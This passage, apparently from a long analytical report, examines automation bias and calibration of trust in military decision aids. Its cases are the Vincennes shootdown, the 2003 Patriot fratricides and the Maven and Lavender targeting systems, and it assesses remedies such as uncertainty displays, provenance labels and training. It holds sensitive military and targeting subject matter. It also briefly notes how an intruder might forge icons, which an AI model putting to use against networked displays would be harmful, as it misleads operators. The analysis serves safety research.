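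Trust and use correlated at 0.68 across all participants. This probably exaggerates how well a person's private belief predicts their behaviour. On the trust questionnaire, participants reported whether they had been willing to accept recommendations in risky and uncertain situations, which is close to reporting whether they had accepted them. The warning also lowered both trust and use, which alone would produce a correlation.

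The heavier load raised acceptance by 20 percentage points among participants who had read the warning, even though their trust stayed equally low. Among the others, it raised acceptance by only two points. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three mouse clicks, whereas a single menu command accepted every current recommendation. As the number of aircraft grew, it became harder for people who doubted the software to act on their doubts.

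Daly concluded that workload weakens the link between trust and use. The difference between the two warned groups was statistically significant, but the conclusion requires workload to affect warned participants more than unwarned ones. A test of that, calculated from Daly's figures, narrowly misses the 5% threshold (p ≈ 0.055). Each group had only ten people, so the result is suggestive and needs repeating.

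David Biros and Gregg Gunsch, who sat on Daly's thesis committee, published a paper with Daly in 2004 on task load, trust and the detection of deception. It apparently draws on the same experiment and also links higher workload to greater reliance on automation. But Daly's participants had no deceptive data to detect. The experiment measured whether they would rely on advice they had reason to suspect, not whether they could spot a false recommendation.

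#### Does a warning help people tell good data from bad?

A warning is most useful if it makes people doubt false information more than true information. Suppose ten out of 100 icons are false. A commander who acts on all of them will take 90 correct actions and make ten mistakes. If a general warning makes the commander ignore half of the icons at random, those numbers fall to 45 and five. The commander makes fewer mistakes, but one in ten of the actions is still wrong.

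Neither Air Force thesis can show whether warnings do better than this. Daly's participants saw only sound recommendations, so the fall in use shows that a warning can make people reject good information, but not whether they would have rejected bad information more often. Fields's second experiment included both true and false identifications, but Fields did not analyze them separately.

In one set of lie-detection experiments, people in situations that encouraged distrust became less accurate at judging both lies and truths. The researchers attributed this partly to greater reliance on false beliefs about how liars behave, though a critic questioned that explanation. An officer who suspects tampering could likewise look for the wrong signs, such as an icon that moves jerkily, even though a competent intruder would make it move smoothly.

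### Does dependence change what people believe?

People who have to depend on one network might come to trust it, since it is uncomfortable to doubt something they need. They might instead become anxious, because they know that nothing will catch its mistakes. Or they might use it without changing their beliefs. No experiment described here tested these predictions by giving some people an alternative and denying it to others. The closest evidence comes from studies of heavy workloads, which leave people with an alternative but make it harder to use.

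That evidence counts against the idea that dependence increases trust. Daly's busiest participants accepted more of the suspect recommendations than the less busy ones did, yet rated their trust slightly lower (3.38 compared with 3.54). In a study by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (*In Automation We Trust?*, 2016), 126 people chose a route for a military convoy when a human and an automated tool gave conflicting advice. Trust in the tool fell as workload rose. Trust could still increase over months of dependence on a network, but Lee and Moray's results suggest that the cause would be the network's good performance.

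Anxiety is harder to rule out. The fall in trust that Pearson and colleagues found could reflect anxiety, but people can trust a system less without being anxious, and these participants could turn to a human adviser. Officers in Fields's second experiment had no outside check and still gave mostly high confidence ratings, though the scoring encouraged them to. None of these studies compared anxiety in people with and without a second source, so this prediction remains largely untested.

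The best-supported prediction is that dependence changes operators' behaviour more than their beliefs. Daly's results fit this prediction, and so do those of a more recent US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). In that study, 17 active-duty military aviators performed four simulated flying tasks at once. Automation was available for each task and was either 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators rated their general tendency to trust technology and their trust in this automation, and the computer recorded when they used it.

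Neither trust rating predicted the aviators' use of the automation. They switched it on more readily for tasks that kept changing, such as tracking a target, and followed more of its prompts when they felt overloaded. A 10% increase in use went with about one extra point of task score, but using the automation did not make the work feel any easier.

Ranes and colleagues call this a "belief-behavior gap". With only 17 aviators, though, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship between trust and use. The link with workload might also run in both directions, since responding to prompts adds work. And the aviators could always fly the task by hand, while an officer with a single networked source has no alternative.

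The study and Daly's experiment together support a cautious extrapolation from Lee and Moray's account. People who distrust a system use it much less when the alternative is easy, but their distrust has less effect when the alternative is laborious. When no alternative exists, distrust can affect only how sure they feel, how long they hesitate and whether they act at all.

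## What do combat accidents and AI targeting systems show?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, with about 290 people on board. The ship had recorded its computers' data second by second, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew told one another, although nobody had asked the crew how sure they were.

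### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays them on consoles. For the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team set the ship's data tapes beside the crew's reports and testimony:

| | Recorded data | What the crew reported |
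|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at missile launch | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | One code, of a type that any aircraft may use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and a wrong version of the other code |
| Route | Inside the airway, about 3.4 nautical miles from its centre | Off the usual line and moving into an attack position |

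The military code probably came from another aircraft. A transponder answers an electronic query with a code, and the sailor responsible for identification queried Flight 655 as it took off from Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield. The marker on his screen followed the airliner, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept receiving replies from the area around the airfield. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The code appeared on a separate indicator, and the main Aegis computers never attached it to the airliner's track.

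The sailor announced a possible F-14, and a crew member typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen. Everyone else who consulted the screen then saw the mistaken inference as a label, without live altitude, which the screen could not show. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, which directed American forces in the Middle East, wrote that the entry amounted to "a positive, authoritative identification".

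When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting over a shared voice circuit that it was descending. His own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air defence had the same figures in front of him, but he passed the reports on without looking. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Crist estimated that he had less than a minute for the final decision. Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship had turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats, which threw books and equipment across the room.

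Nobody has fully explained the reports of descent. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously fit new data to that belief. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have called out the aircraft's range, which was falling, and been understood to mean its altitude. Only the first explanation implies that he was very sure he was watching an F-14. A 1992 thesis listed by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, focused on organisation and context instead of stress.

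Three other crew members supported the report of descent. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. If they had heard it over the voice circuit, their accounts added little evidence to the first.

#### Too little trust in the machine?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn and colleagues, presents the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation, saying that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew failed to recognise this. The inquiry doesn't support such a simple account. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and the system gave the crew no recommendation to reject. The Aegis data fitted a climbing airliner, but Iranian military aircraft also used civilian codes and sometimes followed civilian routes.

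The crew also trusted one piece of equipment too much, since the F-14 label rested on a single transponder reading that never reappeared. They then trusted one another too much when better data were within reach, and neither mistake was a case of algorithm aversion.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis computers' data for tactical information. On the Vincennes, the crew's reports added errors and took the place of the computer data. A second source of information is useful only if it is reasonably accurate and people can tell which source to believe when the two disagree.

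Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this information alone decided the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. He also argued that without the F-14 label the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". Rogers testified that altitude was one piece of information among many. But he had already held his fire at 20 miles, where he had said he would shoot, so he was evidently still open to evidence. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing could have made him wait longer.

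Crowe's argument depends on how likely an unidentified aircraft was to be hostile in the first place. In the month before the accident, American ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and two were to airliners. Airliners seldom needed challenging because most were easy to recognise, although at least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the area in a single week that July. From the challenges alone, a crew could easily infer that an aircraft worth challenging was almost certainly military. Flight 655 was hard to recognise because it had left 27 minutes late, from a shared airfield, and was still fairly low.

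The airliner's silence was also weak evidence. The pilot was busy with the climb and air traffic control and, Fogarty thought, was probably not listening to the emergency frequency. If an airliner and a fighter are about equally likely to ignore a warning, the lack of a reply should barely change anyone's judgment of which one it is.

#### Who had another source?

An officer on the Vincennes stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft, and its captain judged that it was no threat. Two of his sailors recalled identifying it as a "Haj flight", the crews' name for this regular service. They said they had told a senior officer, who did not remember being told. The published timeline, which is partly censored, includes no message giving the captain's assessment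 to the Vincennes.

Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the regional commander, was in a much weaker position. He was aboard a ship in Bahrain with no usable live data link, so he could not check what the Vincennes told him. When Rogers's ship asked him to agree to the engagement, he did, on condition that it warn the aircraft first. Fogarty considered his agreement correct and attributed it partly to his confidence in Rogers and in Aegis. But Less was relying on the crew's spoken account, and the Aegis data, which he could not see, would have contradicted it.

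Hours after the shootdown, the Vincennes repeated its mistaken report of an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first said publicly that the aircraft had been diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The crew of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait had far fewer ways to check what their screen showed. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire missiles with little human involvement. During the invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters.

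On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base when a missile battery's screen marked it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) traces the wrong label to the software's criteria. Programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the known threat from Iraq, and they were broad enough to include a descending jet.

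The Patriot crew checked the classification by querying the Tornado's transponder. They got no answer, but the transponder had a fault that the aircraft's crew didn't know about. The lack of a reply was also one of Patriot's criteria for classifying the aircraft as a missile, so the check repeated part of the evidence for that classification instead of testing it independently.

Another transponder code, which all coalition aircraft used, might have revealed the error, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no data link showing the wider air picture. The RAF's board of inquiry thought this picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

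They had about a minute to decide. If they had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The Army had built over-reliance on the system into its procedures before the crew saw the symbol. The training and the broad criteria point to excessive trust, but this crew also had little that could have contradicted the screen. Under the stricter definition of automation bias, the crew showed it only if they could have obtained contrary evidence with reasonable effort, and a relayed voice call might have taken most of the minute they had.

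American and British investigators also stressed different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and said the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The Ministry of Defence accepted both points but listed the rules as a contributory factor, along with the classification criteria, the training and the missing links. If the rules permit a mistaken shot, a crew's compliance with them is weak evidence that its confidence was justified.

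#### How much confidence did a Patriot label deserve?

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, calculated that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, and Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, none of which caused damage or casualties. The Board judged the missile defence a substantial success.

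When friendly sorties so greatly outnumber missiles, even a very low error rate matters. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles and misclassified only one friendly sortie in 20,000 as a missile. It would raise about two false alarms alongside nine genuine ones, so an operator should be only 82% sure that any given alarm is genuine. The real record was similar. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, counts 11 engagements in the war, two of which hit friendly aircraft. That proportion is rough because he groups the Tornado with the ballistic missile engagements, although the software had labelled it differently. The label "anti-radiation missile" may have deserved much less confidence than "ballistic missile".

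The Defense Science Board also criticised the assumption that air defence systems routinely share and match their data. The links and software to do this were "simply not there", it wrote, and a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

#### The second aircraft

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, describes how commanders tried to add a second check before firing after the Tornado shootdown. They left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, a launcher fired at once. The interceptor reached the place where the missile should have been, searched for a target with its own seeker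 and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

According to Hawley, nobody made a considered decision to shoot, and the officer either didn't know or had forgotten what the order would do in that mode. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) instead reports Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. The accounts are compatible if everyone believed the false track but the officer hadn't yet meant to fire at it. Agreement among the three posts would be poor evidence of a missile if they were looking at one shared track, or if the same interference had affected both batteries' radars.

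An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. His objection is reasonable, but he was hardly neutral, since he had warned in 1992 about relying on automatic mode. The Defense Science Board was more cautious than either and wrote that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

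People in the field already had some reason to doubt the Patriot system's screens. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a reporter named Riggs recalls that they showed ballistic missiles that did not exist, or labelled American aircraft as missiles. He once saw a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, run into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

After a Patriot unit shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, and in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the order harmed nobody. If one had been aimed at troops, distrusting the system could have led to more deaths than trusting it had.

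### Many sensors behind one screen

Better links would have helped the lone battery in Kuwait, but they also change what an operator depends on. Someone who once compared radar data, a radio report and a photograph may now see one symbol that software makes from all three.

Software can match reports wrongly, as the sailor on the Vincennes did when he attached one aircraft's code to another aircraft. When software makes this mistake, no sailor is there to remember where the code came from. The software must also choose between conflicting identifications and determine when a report is too old to use. Even ten good sensors can't remove doubt about whether it combined their reports correctly, as the earlier calculation for shared channels showed.

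A merged display can act as a single networked source even when hundreds of sensors feed it, unless the operator can quickly trace a symbol back to the original image, the time of the report or the person who made it.

Ships with powerful sensors and links to other ships can still misidentify aircraft. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the accident to many problems, some of them systemic. One was the strain of a drone and missile attack that came earlier than the crew expected.

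#### Maven

The US military's Maven Smart System uses computer vision, machine learning and data integration to help people identify targets. In their paper on West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 people. They also write that Maven cut the time for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Since 2,000 people to 20 is the same ratio, the two figures may describe a single saving in staff rather than separate savings in staff and time.

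Kahn and colleagues also cite reporting that Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war with Iran. Senior commanders reportedly received information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. These claims cover speed and volume, but don't include an error rate, the time people spent checking each target, or how confident anyone was.

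Staffing affects how thoroughly each target can be checked. Suppose a headquarters considers 300 targets in a day and everyone works 12 hours. Twenty people can spend 48 minutes of combined work on each target, while 2,000 could spend 80 hours. Much of the larger staff's work was presumably copying, searching and passing messages, which software can do better. But some of them would have handled the original reports and might have noticed that one looked wrong.

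Faster targeting can also increase the number of mistakes without making any single decision less reliable. If 2% of target entries are wrong, a force that strikes 50 targets will hit one wrong target on average, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit 20. In both cases, operators who are 98% confident in each target would be perfectly calibrated.

Old data are especially hard to spot on a merged display. For example, a building that housed a military unit three years ago might now be a clinic. A satellite photograph taken this morning shows that the building is still there, image-recognition software matches its shape, and the coordinates agree with the target list. None of these checks tests who uses the building. An operator might feel surer after each one, although all the evidence of a military purpose comes from the same three-year-old entry.

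If a strike hit that clinic, investigators could establish fairly quickly that the entry was out of date. To blame automation bias, they would also need to know what the operator's screen showed and what contrary evidence the operator could have reached in time. To blame AI for selecting the target, they would need to show that software had proposed it, because an analyst could have added the entry by hand years earlier. Early allegations after a strike often fail to distinguish these claims.

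#### Lavender

The dispute over Israel's Lavender system is about how long people spent checking the targets it marked. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him that they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. He reported that they did this even though they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

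The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing reporting by Dwoskin from later in 2024, conclude that the claim that reviews lasted seconds was probably incorrect. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were prepared to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

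It is well established that Israel used Lavender in Gaza to help find suspected militants, but the usual length and quality of the human review remain in dispute. Anonymous officers can describe what they did without knowing how typical it was, and a rule requiring an independent examination doesn't prove that one took place. Kahn and colleagues give their judgement in a footnote and say the wider controversy is outside the scope of their paper.

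If commanders did accept a known error rate, the problem would differ from automation bias. A commander who approves strikes while believing that one name in ten is wrong may be well calibrated. The objection would then be to the risk the commander accepted for other people, and better calibration would not resolve that objection.

The length of a review also matters less than the information it adds. Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and two of those ten are women. Checking each target's sex removes the two women and leaves 90 correct names out of 98, so justified confidence rises only from 90% to 92%. Rereading the data Lavender already used for an hour might add no more than that, while a short call to someone with separate knowledge of the person could add much more.

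### Confidence reconstructed afterwards

Inquiries begin with failures, which makes confident people look less reliable than they are. Suppose crews make 1,000 decisions, feel 99% sure of each and are right 990 times. Their confidence is perfectly calibrated, but an investigator who studies only the ten failures will find that every crew was very confident and wrong. To judge calibration, the investigator would also need the 990 correct decisions, including decisions to hold fire, but armed forces rarely investigate correct decisions.

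The accident reports also contain little direct evidence of how sure anyone was. Rogers told investigators that his confidence in two of his people was as high as it could be, both before and after the shootdown, but he was describing trust in colleagues and didn't give a probability that the aircraft was hostile. The Patriot crews' decision to fire shows that they were sure enough to act, but under threat of a missile they might have fired at 95% confidence or at 55%.

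Memory is an unreliable substitute for missing information. One sailor on the Vincennes said he could not get the altitude of 7,800 feet out of his mind. The tapes show that Flight 655 did pass through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. He apparently misremembered the reading as coming from just before the launch, when it would have seemed to justify the decision to fire.

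The captain of the Sides provides an unusual comparison because he watched the same aircraft in the same few minutes and reached the right conclusion. But his ship wasn't fighting gunboats, and the airliner wasn't heading towards it. He and his crew also gave their accounts after learning that the aircraft was an airliner, so they may have remembered being surer than they were.

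## Can displays, explanations and training bring confidence into line with accuracy?

An operator can't match confidence to accuracy if a red icon with a 60% chance of being right looks the same as one with a 95% chance. The most direct remedy is to show the difference on the screen.

### Showing uncertainty

A probability helps because the right decision often depends on whether it exceeds a threshold. If treating a road against ice costs £1,000 and leaving an icy road untreated costs £5,000, treatment is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice exceeds 20%. A road manager given only a forecast of 1°C has to guess whether the chance is that high.

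In a 2009 experiment, Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn gave people temperature forecasts and asked whether to protect roads. *Designing Environmental Uncertainty Information for Experts and Non-Experts* (Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues, 2020) reports that people made more economically rational decisions when the forecast included its uncertainty. When participants had a single-figure forecast and could also use the uncertainty, 85% did. People decided equally well whether the uncertainty was shown as a box plot or as a frequency in words. The experiment is good evidence about decisions, but better decisions don't prove that people's confidence matched their accuracy.

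Numerical probabilities may also protect trust after a mistake. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, report that they seem to counteract the damage that forecast errors and false alarms do to trust. If a map shows a 70% chance that a vehicle is hostile and the company finds that it is friendly, the officer has less reason to conclude that the system is broken. Words are a poor substitute for numbers, because people have taken "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%. People can also misread colours. In one test of the old US terrorism alert scale, 57.8% of participants ranked its colours in an order that conflicted with the intended one.

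Military evidence is more limited. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) describes an experiment with the Tactical Awareness Kit, a digital map for soldiers. Software identified targets in a simulated operation, and the map showed how uncertain each identification was. One design printed the probabilities in a label beside the target. The other used a dot that users had to hover over to read the details. The label gave users the highest situational awareness and ensured that they read all the relevant probabilities. The sample was small, and the experimenters measured situational awareness but not users' confidence in their decisions.

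A test with American soldiers was less encouraging. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports results from 29 of the 36 soldiers who took part. In virtual reality, the soldiers used camouflage patterns to decide whether an approaching figure was a friend or an enemy. They always saw a box around the figure, and sometimes they also saw an AI's estimate of the threat, shown as either a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots.

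There was little evidence that the estimates changed the overall error rate, but with them soldiers largely lost their usual caution about calling a distant figure an enemy. When a distant figure wore an unmixed camouflage pattern, an estimated 18% of soldiers' "enemy" answers were wrong with only the box, compared with 38% of their "friendly" answers. With the dots, the error rates were 33% and 37%. The ranges of uncertainty are wide, so the size of the change is doubtful.

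Gardony and colleagues inferred from soldiers' answers that the soldiers trusted the AI more when they could not see well. Answering quickly may be part of the explanation, because the soldiers took an average of 3.3 seconds to answer, while the AI's estimate became more accurate as the figure approached.

#### When a number misleads

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that advisers may persuade people more when they acknowledge uncertainty by putting a confidence interval, a range of plausible values, around an estimate. This is useful if the range is accurate. But an operator who sees "83%, plus or minus 4" may assume that somebody has carefully measured the system's reliability, even if the software's figures have never matched its record in the field.

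The way a display expresses a probability can also affect how likely an event seems. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) describes a study in which clinicians judged a psychiatric patient more likely to become violent when told that 10 out of 100 similar patients would do so than when told that the patient had a 10% chance. A row of dots could likewise make a small threat feel larger than the equivalent percentage would.

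Expertise doesn't remove these difficulties. Mulder and colleagues asked 138 people to choose a ship after seeing sea-ice forecasts. Forecast producers and academics averaged 1.81 rational decisions out of three, and everyone else averaged 1.67, while guessing would have averaged 1.5. The scoring may explain part of these low scores. A small ship cost £1,000, plus £8,000 if the ice was too thick, and a large ship cost £5,000. At a 50% chance of thick ice, both ships had an expected cost of £5,000, but the researchers set the break-even point at 56% and so counted only the small ship as correct.

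Finally, the number on the screen may leave out a source of error. In the ridge example, a sensor's 90% falls to 86% once the commander allows for a 10% chance of a network fault. A display could state separately how much its designers trust the calculation. People seem able to use such a statement. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) found that people considered both the uncertainty in a forecast and the forecaster's confidence in the model behind it.

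### Showing the age and origin of each report

The commander can't tell from a percentage beside each icon whether two icons represent separate sightings or one sighting and a copy. If both possibilities are equally likely, the justified confidence that the contact is hostile is 94%, as calculated earlier. A record of each icon's origin would change that to 90% if one is a copy, or 98.8% if the sightings are separate.

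To show a commander whether two icons represent separate sightings, software has to give each observation its own number and keep that number when somebody relays the report. It also has to record who or what made the observation and which reports a merged icon contains. If two icons carry the same observation number, the second adds no new sighting.

A report's age should be counted from the moment of observation. Counting from when the report reached the network would have made the reports at Fort Benning look about six minutes newer than they were. Suppose a scout's report justifies 90% confidence that a halted vehicle is hostile, and half of such vehicles drive away every 20 minutes. The chance that a hostile vehicle is still there falls to 45% after 20 minutes and 22.5% after 40. The scout's identification is still as reliable as when it was made, but it has become a poor reason to shell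 that spot.

There is some evidence that people use information about sources when they can see it. In Yousif and colleagues' experiment about a bear, readers gave little extra weight to four articles that visibly relied on one witness. Joslyn and Savelli describe an experiment in which people combined conflicting readings from several sensors. Those who saw a graphic of each sensor's uncertainty gave more weight to the reliable sensors, while those who saw only single values tended to take a simple average.

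Weighting readings by their reliability can change an estimate greatly. If one sensor puts a tank 1,000 metres away with a typical error of 100 metres, and a second, independent sensor puts it at 1,400 metres with a typical error of 300, the simple average is 1,200 metres but the weighted average is 1,040. No published experiment seems to have tested whether labels showing the age and origin of information improve military operators' calibration, so the case for them is mostly indirect.

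Where a display shows information probably matters as much as what it shows. The Tactical Awareness Kit experiment suggests that busy users may miss information they have to hover over an icon to see, so the age of a report should probably be visible beside the icon. A map could also draw a circle around an old icon to show how far the vehicle might have travelled since the report. But people often mistake a picture of uncertainty for a picture of the thing itself, which Joslyn and Savelli call the "deterministic construal error". For example, people shown a widening band of possible hurricane paths have inferred that the damage would increase over time. An officer could similarly think a growing circle means that the enemy force is growing.

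In one experiment with successive forecasts, inconsistency increased trust, perhaps because it alerted people to the uncertainty and made them more careful. Designers may therefore have less reason to fear that showing that an icon changed from "friendly" to "hostile" seven minutes ago will make the system look unreliable.

Labels can't guarantee that a report is true. An intruder who plants an icon may also plant a scout's name and a recent time. A digital signature can make this harder by showing which device sent the report, but the enemy may have captured the device, or the scout may have mistaken a friendly vehicle for a hostile one. Labels also have to be accurate, as the swapped labels in the manhunt game showed.

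### Explaining an AI's output

Explanations often make an AI's advice more convincing without helping the operator notice when it is wrong. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies for *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) and concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

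In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and an operator accepts 70% of both the right and the wrong ones. If an explanation raises both rates to 85%, the operator accepts 68 right recommendations instead of 56, and 17 wrong ones instead of 14. One in five accepted recommendations is still wrong, so if the operator now feels surer of each one, calibration has become worse.

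Explanations work better when they make the AI's answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Showing the AI's route reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where finding the way unaided took a lot of work, but not in easy ones. A drawn route is easy to check because a wrong one runs into a wall. The closest military equivalent may be the original photograph with the supposed tank outlined, so that an operator can look for the turret. An operator could not check a list of the model's numerical weights in this way.

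#### A sound explanation of a false input

Even a perfect account of an AI's reasoning doesn't show that the information it started from was true. If software on the Vincennes had explained the label "F-14", it could have cited the military transponder code. That would have explained the label accurately, but the code probably came from another aircraft. To find this out, the crew needed evidence about the code itself, such as the direction it came from or a second reading.

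Highlighting the turret in a photograph can show why software identified a tank, but not whether the tank is still there. The operator needs to know when the photograph was taken to judge that, and needs another source to check whether an enemy has altered the image.

An explanation of a system's reasoning can still keep operators from counting the same evidence twice. If the Patriot crew in Kuwait had seen a list of the software's criteria, they would have known that the software had already counted the missing transponder reply, and they might have given their own query less weight.

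Operators also need to know which distinctions an AI tool can make. Guidance from US Army trainers on DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes AI tools that units used to identify vehicles during exercises. The tools could tell tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, but not tanks from infantry fighting vehicles, or one country's vehicles from another's. An explanation that highlighted the tracks would correctly show why a tool classified a vehicle as tracked, but would give an operator no reason to believe it was an enemy tank.

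### Training with errors and making a judgement first

Operators who have never seen a system fail may not know when to check it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures during training would help. Their 24 participants managed a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice than the others did. This reduced the risk of commission errors but didn't eliminate it.

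Errors in training should resemble the ones operators will face. A trainee who sees only frozen screens and missing maps learns to recognise a failed network, which may not help them spot a plausible icon in the wrong place. Trainees also need to see a realistic proportion of correct cases. If half the icons in an exercise are wrong but only one in 50 is wrong in the field, the exercise could teach them to reject good information.

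People can learn calibration by making many predictions and finding out what happened. In a forecasting competition that lasted several years, participants were overconfident by about three percentage points, and training and teamwork reduced this to one point. Unlike these forecasters, who received clear outcomes, an officer who shells a ridge may never learn what was there. An exercise can supply the outcomes because the organisers know where every vehicle was. To teach calibration, they would have to ask officers how sure they were of each decision before revealing the outcome, and afterwards show them, for example, that their "90% sure" decisions were right 75% of the time.

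The Army trainers' guidance recommends human teams instead of AI for positive identification of vehicles. It advises commanders to pair drone operators with forward observers, who direct artillery, so that the observers can validate targets and provide tactical context. This adds a second person with relevant training, but if both watch the same drone's video, they still have only one view of the target.

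#### Deciding before the advice appears

Another method is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they have to look at the evidence and any disagreement becomes obvious. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested this and two other ways of making people think, such as imposing a wait before the advice appeared. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so users might resist them or try to bypass them.

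Answering before consulting the AI takes time, and it may also make people attached to their first answer. In *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2019) tested a related exercise in ten studies about sports results and other people's preferences. Participants assigned a probability to each possible outcome. Hu and Simmons expected this to reduce overconfidence, but it usually increased it, apparently because it reinforced what participants already believed. An operator who carefully sets out a case for "friendly" before consulting the AI might therefore dismiss a correct warning.

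The method also helps a commander less when the network is the only source, because there is no separate view to judge. Before looking at the icon, the commander could still estimate what share of contacts in the area are hostile. Tversky and Griffin found in their coin experiments that people tend to neglect the starting odds, and making this estimate first might counter that tendency.

### When people trust AI too little

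Most of these remedies aim to make people question a machine more, but in some tasks people already question it too much. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid online participants to classify statements as true or false, sometimes showing them an AI's well-calibrated estimate of the probability that a statement was true.

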